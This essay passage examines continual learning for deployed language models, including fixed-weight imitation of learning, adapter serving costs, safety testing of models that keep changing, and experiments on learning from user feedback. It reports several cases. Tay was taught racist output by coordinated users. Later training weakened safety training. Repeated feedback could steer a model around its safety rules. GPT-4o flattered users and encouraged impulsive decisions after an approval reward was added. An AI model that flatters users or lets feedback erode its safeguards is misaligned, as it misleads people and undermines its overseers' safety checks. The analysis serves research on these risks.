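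It was also unclear whether the system kept its old skills. No version fell more than 5 points on earlier exercises, but the later gains were about that size too, and the system hadn't recorded which exercise each attempt belonged to. A firm could easily make the same mistake if its model gained 2 points a month on new invoices and lost 2 points on old ones, because a test this coarse would detect neither change.

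### Can a fixed model imitate a learner?

All this effort would be unnecessary if a model with fixed weights could imitate the way a person learns. An argument against this possibility circulated among AI safety researchers. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each next move in recordings of DQN, the Atari program, as DQN goes from random play to skill over a million weight updates. They then fix the transformer's weights. The transformer might copy DQN's play at any recorded stage. But to keep improving as DQN would, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight updates using only temporary calculations on its context.

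An ideal imitator could consider every possible program, so it would eventually find DQN's learning program, but a transformer can only find the closest approximation of that program that its own network can compute. On this view, a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. That month might lead Joe to years of work in a field that no training text describes.

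The argument is against Amodei's hope that longer contexts will be enough. Suppose his "country of geniuses" were sealed off for a century. Human geniuses would develop whole new sciences in that time, but models with fixed weights would have to hold all those sciences in their contexts and notes. The argument's proponent doubts that a model could understand and extend a truly new field from a textbook in its context, and adds that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

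One critic replied that this definition of learning is too narrow, because a system that filled a database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks, and used them, would surely have learned something. The proponent answered that storing information differs from forming new ways of thinking. Another critic suggested that a model could learn in its context, train what it learned into its weights and repeat. The proponent accepted that something like this might work, but said the learning would then come from the program that changes the weights, not from imitation.

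Self-distillation is a form of what the critic proposed, so the argument supports updating a language model's weights and doesn't count against starting from one. The argument also assumes that language models learn only by imitation, but current models have been trained extensively with reinforcement learning.

The evidence rules out the broadest reading of the argument, that fixed weights can't contain a learning method at all. Garg and colleagues' network worked out new linear functions from its prompt, and GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games. But linear functions are a narrow class, and the games use familiar ideas such as doors and keys. Nobody has yet compared having a model read a large, entirely unfamiliar body of knowledge with training the model on it. The argument is most plausible for that kind of learning, which most jobs, such as checking invoices, don't require.

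Regular retraining by the developer may not meet the need either. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a company that adds its users' successful sessions to each month's training. This would improve the model's general knowledge, but the model still wouldn't remember how far it had got in a particular piece of work, so a firm would need notes for that.

### A separate model for every customer

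Changing the weights for each customer is expensive even if nothing is forgotten. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Providers save money by serving many users together, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user. They can't do this if every user has different weights.

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If 50 customers share it, the chips read 140 gigabytes to generate one token for each customer. If each customer had a full copy, the chips would read 7,000 gigabytes. LoRA adapters avoid most of this extra reading. A rank-16 adapter on four 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrices in each of 80 layers takes about 0.17 gigabytes, so the shared model and 50 adapters total about 148 gigabytes.

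Titans falls between these extremes, because each user needs only a separate memory network and a record of recent updates that is just as large. Hope has to store much more for each user, since almost all its weights can change. The overhang essay therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates shared by many customers and private models for companies that can pay for them. An engineer can cost a company more than $200,000 a year, so a private model that knew the business as well as she did could be worth a lot of computing. The wholesaler would probably have to use an adapter instead.

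### Testing a model that keeps changing

At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Some evidence supports her concern. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites a benchmark on which training models on a series of new tasks weakened their safety training as well as their general ability, even though nobody was trying to make them unsafe.

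The overhang essay describes a subtler risk. If a model has learned to refuse to deceive people, later learning could shift what it classes as deception. It might then comply with a request it used to refuse, even though its rule against deception hasn't changed.

A provider could test every new version and reject the bad ones, as Schröder's system did. But if 1,000 firms each updated a model every night, there would be 365,000 versions a year. Automatic tests might cover the main dangers, but each version wouldn't get the weeks of expert attention that a major release gets. The essay predicts that developers will rely more on monitoring models in use and on limiting what later learning can change.

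In February 2026, Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that current agents are easier to keep aligned because they all have the same fixed weights, and that continual learning would bring new alignment problems. He was sceptical that continual learning is necessary, and suggested that the world could perhaps make AI safe partly by not building it. He doubted that countries would agree to many limits on AI, but thought a treaty against this particular path was at least worth considering.

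His suggestion has little downside if contexts and notes are enough, as he expects, but a large one if Sutton is right that the weights must change. It also wouldn't keep an agent's behaviour constant, because a year of notes can change it too. Notes are easier to supervise, though, since the wholesaler's manager can read them and delete a bad rule, which she can't do with weights. Adapters generated from written corrections would keep part of that advantage if someone still checked what the model did with them.

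## How much can a model learn from the people who use it?

Every way of updating a model in use needs some means of deciding what the model should learn. In Schröder's system a program checked each attempt, and in the self-distillation experiments researchers supplied expert answers. A deployed model seldom has either, but it has users who complain, rephrase their requests, say thank you or give up. These reactions cost nothing extra to collect and concern work that people want done. However, a reaction shows only what a user thought of an answer, and the user may be joking, polite or mistaken.

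### Four early trials

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people talked to it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours it was repeating users' words and producing racially charged messages of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Repeating someone's words takes no learning, so Tay is weak evidence of how fast a chatbot can learn. Tay did show that some people will deliberately try to teach a public system the wrong things.

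*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that was more selective about what it imitated. It made small talk with paid workers, and a separate network estimated from each reply whether the person was satisfied. If the person seemed satisfied, their reply became an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. If not, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said, and it was later trained to predict the person's answer. The researchers called it a self-feeding chatbot because they could retrain it on these examples without anyone labelling them.

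Each bot had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. The accuracy of a bot that started with 20,000 examples of people talking to each other rose from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent after it trained on an additional 60,000 examples of each new kind. The accuracy of one that started with 131,000 rose only from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent. An answer to "What should I have said instead?" helped about three times as much as an ordinary reply, probably because it concerned a mistake the bot had just made.

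Hancock and colleagues found that using the bot's uncertainty to predict its mistakes worked hardly better than counting every reply as a mistake. A network that read the person's response, trained on just 1,000 rated examples, caught 84 per cent of the mistakes, and 84 per cent of the replies it flagged were mistakes. Training the bot on its own well-received replies cut its accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7 per cent. Imitating the other person worked because both sides of small talk have the same role, but a system that imitated the wholesaler's clerk would start giving instructions to her.

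In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a model with 175 billion weights that could search the internet and keep notes about the person it was talking to. Users could rate each message with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and give a reason. The paper's title says that the bot "continually learns", but a footnote explains that training happens in large batches and the model doesn't change while people use it.

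The delay gave Meta time to filter the data. In a test in which half the users were trolls, ordinary training led to an error rate of 31 per cent. Removing suspicious messages one by one cut it to 19 per cent. Also considering each user's whole record cut it to 12 per cent, since one odd label may be a slip but many from the same person are probably deliberate. A filter given the trolls' identities would have cut it to 8 per cent.

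*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes 353,000 conversations that Meta collected between the public and its bot. In about 30 per cent of those studied, the user was abusive or tried to provoke the bot. Users' ratings were also unreliable. Independent raters approved of 82.5 per cent of the bot's unrated messages and 89.7 per cent of those with a thumbs-up, so a thumbs-up added little information. They also approved of 53 per cent of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical.

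Meta nevertheless used this material to train a better version, and the share of good replies rose from 85.3 to 94.4 per cent. But the reward model used in training had also learned from the independent raters' labels, so the gain doesn't show how much the bot could have learned from the public alone.

The fourth trial let a system ask for what it needed. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, built an agent that posted questions under strangers' photographs on Instagram, such as what material a table was made of. It trained on the reward

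$$R = \alpha\, R_{\text{interaction}} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{knowledge}}$$

The first part was high for questions that people were likely to answer, judging by earlier replies. The second was high where the agent's image-recognition model was uncertain. The parameter α set the balance between them.

Over eight months and 236,000 questions, the share of questions that got a useful answer rose from 22 to 33 per cent. The model's accuracy on new images and questions rose from 18.1 to 39.4 per cent. An agent that sought only new information asked questions that were too much work to answer, such as whether some tools were for left-handed people. Its reply rate fell to 12.3 per cent, and its accuracy levelled off at 31.4 per cent. Another agent, which sought only replies, got many by asking about the colour of shirts, but its recognition model didn't improve.

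The same number of labels from existing datasets raised accuracy only from 11.2 to 17.5 per cent, so people's answers about their own pictures were unusually useful. The agent still needed supervision from paid workers, who vetted every question before it went online.

### Feedback in ordinary conversations

BlenderBot 3's users rated only about 4.5 per cent of its messages. People say much more about an answer in their next message, and Meta later developed a way to use those messages, called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) first had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

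| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Corrections and clarifications were about 21 times as common as praise. After the fifth turn they made up 83 per cent of user messages, since people still talking to a model by then are mostly trying to get one answer right.

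RLHI uses this material in two ways. The first starts from a user's correction. Suppose the wholesaler's manager asks for a summary of late deliveries, gets three paragraphs of general remarks and replies, "Give me the numbers." The model rewrites its summary using that comment. RLHI then pairs the rewrite with the original and marks the rewrite as better. It discards pairs in which a reward model scores the rewrite lower than the original, then uses a further filter to remove pairs of poor quality.

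Most requests get no correction, so the second way relies on the user's past conversations. A model condenses them into a short profile, for instance that she likes figures and dislikes long introductions. It then writes 64 answers to one of her requests. The reward model scores them using the profile, and the best and worst form a pair. Profiles are useful because people want different things. In a sample of 5,000 users, half preferred full answers with background, and 36 per cent preferred short ones.

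Both ways train on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x, p)}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *p* is the profile, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the better and worse answers. π₀ is the model before this training, and π_θ is the model being trained. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model reacts to each pair. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and σ is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, the difference between the logarithms is ln 2 − ln ½ = ln 4, and σ rises to 0.8. Lowering the probability of the worse answer matters,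 since fine-tuning on the better answers alone gave weaker results.

The researchers applied RLHI to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They also trained versions without the user's comment or profile, which makes it possible to see what the users added:

| Version | Fit to the individual user | Overall user test | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.2 | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the user's comment | 52.5 | 46.3 | 34.7 |
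| Rewrites guided by the comment | 54.6 | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Ranking without a profile | 52.7 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking with a profile | 61.0 | 51.3 | 77.9 |

The first two columns give the percentage of comparisons in which another language model rated the model's answer above ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a general test of following instructions, and its scores here include a correction for long answers. User profiles contributed almost nothing to the 77.9 per cent result, because the same method without them reached 77.0, but they added 8.3 points to the score for how well answers suited the individual. Ten human participants also preferred the models trained with RLHI to the original in 73 to 74 per cent of comparisons.

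RLHI with rewrites also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues had no suitable conversations for this experiment, so they simulated them from 10,000 wrong mathematics solutions in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps. The simulated user told the model roughly where the mistake was without correcting it. A model can therefore learn from having a mistake pointed out, even without a correction. But someone who asks for help with a problem because she can't solve it may not be able to find the mistake.

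The main experiment used old conversations with real users. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new answers to fit around them, so the complaints had originally been about ChatGPT's answers. No user was still there to react when the model changed. Most of the benefit also depended on filtering the rewrites with a reward model, which had learned elsewhere what a good answer looks like. With the filter, the rewrites improved the user test by 23.4 points and the standard tests by 17.7, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it.

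### Learning from the next message

Rewriting an answer and scoring it with a reward model takes extra machinery. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a paper from March 2026, did without both by using self-distillation. Once the user's next message *o* has arrived, the model looks again at its earlier answer *y* to the conversation *x*. For each token it calculates how much more or less likely it would have been to write that token if it had seen the message first:

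$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Given the complaint, "YES" remains likely but the rest of the sentence doesn't. If the probability of the comma falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its *A* is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes the comma less likely next time. When the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities with and without that message are nearly equal, so the model hardly changes.

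Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights improved slightly on all five tests, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard questions about mathematics and programming. A model half that size gained more on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the hard questions. With conversations chosen at random, the larger model's gains shrank, and its score on the hard questions fell below its starting score. Again, these were stored chats in which older OpenAI models had written the answers.

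Learning a user's preferences was much faster, at least with simulated users. One wanted summaries that were short, casual and suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a small model beat its original version in more than 85 per cent of comparisons, and after 200, it won more than 95 per cent. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour. It could also learn three compatible preferences in turn without losing the first.

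The trained model did as well as one that had the user's preferences written into its prompt, and sometimes better. Written preferences would therefore have worked nearly as well as training if anyone had known what to write. The advantage of learning from conversation is that the user doesn't have to work out her preferences first, because the model can infer them from what she objects to.

The method does not protect against a user who objects to a correct answer. If the clerk wrongly insists that the surcharge applies to every haulier, a model that accepts her claim will assign a lower probability in hindsight to its earlier, correct answer, and training will make it less likely to give that answer again. The paper also warns that people could use repeated feedback to steer a model around its safety rules.

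### Thanks for a failed attempt

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) is the most direct test of learning on the job from users. It followed small models through 127 simulated working lives, most of them 14 days long and some a year. In the main experiments, a model with 600 million weights did 30 tasks a day in WebShop, an imitation online shop, where it had to find and buy what a customer asked for. A judge then chose which attempts were worth learning from, and the model trained on those overnight by updating a LoRA adapter. Each morning it took an exam on 50 requests it never practised.

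Only the judge differed between these five groups. The untrained model scored about 13 out of 100.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| User's verdict | Clear approval, read without error | 41.6 |
| Model alone | The model's opinion of its attempt | 27.0 |
| Model and user | The same, after reading the user's reaction | 23.1 |
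| None | No training | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves improved at first, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp ran five more of these models, with the user's words, for a year. They peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended at 5, while the model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64. Three adapter designs meant to preserve earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

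Kongsilp then had a separate small model judge each attempt from only the request and the user's reaction. The learning model couldn't influence this judge, which did reasonably well while the simulated users reacted plainly. The next simulated users behaved more like people. One shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The learning model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this the top score, so the failed attempt became a lesson. Three of the five lives collapsed after one to three such lessons on the first night and scored between 0 and 3 from then on.

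An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, then whether the verdict was good. It wrongly classified 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8 per cent. Four of its five lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after one polite farewell. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from about 2 attempts a day, compared with 20 for models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline. Some earlier lives had even fewer lessons but kept their gains for two weeks.

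Even a perfect reading of users' reactions could not have solved the last problem. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job, the customer sees the conversation but not the database in which the agent changes bookings and orders. Customers sincerely thanked agents that had charged the wrong card or missed a detail. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted were failures. The exam score of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23 to 4 per cent.

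Even when models of the same size learned only from real successes, their overall score on this job fell from 23 to 13 per cent. About three quarters of the examples they learned from were airline bookings, where they succeeded most often. They got better at bookings and worse at shop orders and telephone problems.

Across 97 of the two-week WebShop lives, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final exam score. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night is a better test, since all the models began at about the same level. In seven of the 20 lives with the separate judge, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and its model had never learned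 anything.

These models were very small, which may have mattered. On WebShop they mostly learned to finish a purchase. They bought something on 19 per cent of exam tasks at the start and on 99 per cent after two weeks with true outcomes, but they chose products no better than before. One bad lesson could easily undo such a simple habit, while a subtler skill in a larger model might survive. A larger model might also judge itself better, but interpreting what people say may remain difficult. The model with 32 billion weights that labelled the judge's training data mistook half of the polite complaints it had written itself for approval.

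A model's rate of success also affects how many bad lessons it gets from the same customers. If it succeeds at a share *s* of its tasks, and customers thank it after a share *t* of successes and *f* of failures, the share of failures among the thanked attempts is

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f + s\,t}$$

Suppose customers thank an agent after 90 per cent of its successes and 50 per cent of its failures, and it learns from the tasks they thank it for. Failures will make up 69 per cent of its lessons if it succeeds at 20 per cent of its tasks (0.40/(0.40 + 0.18)), but only 6 per cent if it succeeds at 90 per cent. A current leading model doing ordinary work would therefore start with a much smaller share of failures among its lessons than Kongsilp's did. But those lessons would seldom concern the hard tasks it had yet to master, and any mistakes among them would be ones the customer couldn't see.

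The users were simulated too. Kongsilp wrote the WebShop customers, and a Google model played those in τ²-bench. Real people might be ruder, which would help the model learn, or they might leave without saying anything. So it is uncertain how often any particular reaction misleads a model. It is more certain that customers can't report on a database they have never seen.

### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

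OpenAI showed on a much larger scale what can happen when a company trains a model on approval. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much weight on short-term feedback.

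OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a mixture of rewards, including rewards for being correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this new reward weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

To see how changing the weights can do this, suppose a manager asks ChatGPT whether to send the haulier an angry letter. The scores in this example are invented.

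| Reply | Quality | User's approval | Quality 80%, approval 20% | Quality 40%, approval 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait a day and leave out the insults" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| "You're right to be furious, send it" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Training now favours the second reply, though neither the replies nor the manager's opinion of them has changed. She rates the reply before the haulier has read the letter, so her thumbs-up is what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement.

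Trying the update on a small number of users first didn't reveal the problem either, because they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users. It later called this the wrong decision. Since training and the trial both relied partly on users' approval, the trial was a poor check on the training. OpenAI thinks its ratings data was only one of several causes, and it hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects.

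### What companies do with live data

OpenAI's account also describes how the company used live data in 2025. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each, its staff tested many small changes separately, combined them, trained the model further and ran checks. They then compared the updated model with the existing one on a sample of users, using ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.

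This resembles BlenderBot 3's batches and Cursor's pooled training far more than Tay's supposed real-time learning, so Javed's objection to pooled data applies here too. ChatGPT adapts to individual users partly through its memory of them, and OpenAI found that this memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for flattery, give its expert testers more say, and allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user trials went well. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage advice that people regret within weeks, though people can stay satisfied with wrong advice for years.

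### What users can and cannot teach

People are the best source for their own preferences and for facts about their own situation. If the manager says a letter is too formal for her, no one else can overrule her. The largest improvements from users' own messages or profiles involved this kind of personal knowledge, as in the personal fit of the RLHI models and the rapid changes of style under self-distillation. The strangers in Krishna and colleagues' study could likewise say what their own tables were made of. The wholesaler's clerk could teach a system how to address each supplier and what surcharge the haulier has agreed.

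Users can also teach a system tasks whose results they can see. A programmer notices when code won't run, and a shopper notices when the shoes are the wrong size. The system still has to distinguish real judgments from politeness and discard malicious feedback. This may leave little usable feedback, which is a much smaller problem for a provider with millions of users than for a single firm.

Expert skills are harder to learn this way, because the people who most need help are often the least able to judge it. A patient can report that a headache has gone but can't tell from a reassuring answer whether the diagnosis was right. An accountant could point out a wrong step in a tax calculation, while her client might approve of whichever version gave the lower bill. For such work the system needs an outside check, such as a proof checker, a laboratory result or a second expert.

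Some of these checks arrive later without anyone having to ask. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do as well as what they say, since people don't return parcels or cancel bookings to be polite. Such evidence can be slow, and it has its own biases, because many people keep shoes that don't fit. The wholesaler already receives more reliable evidence in each supplier's monthly statement, which lists what the firm still owes. Comparing the statements with the payments would expose many mistakes in work that the clerk had thanked the system for.
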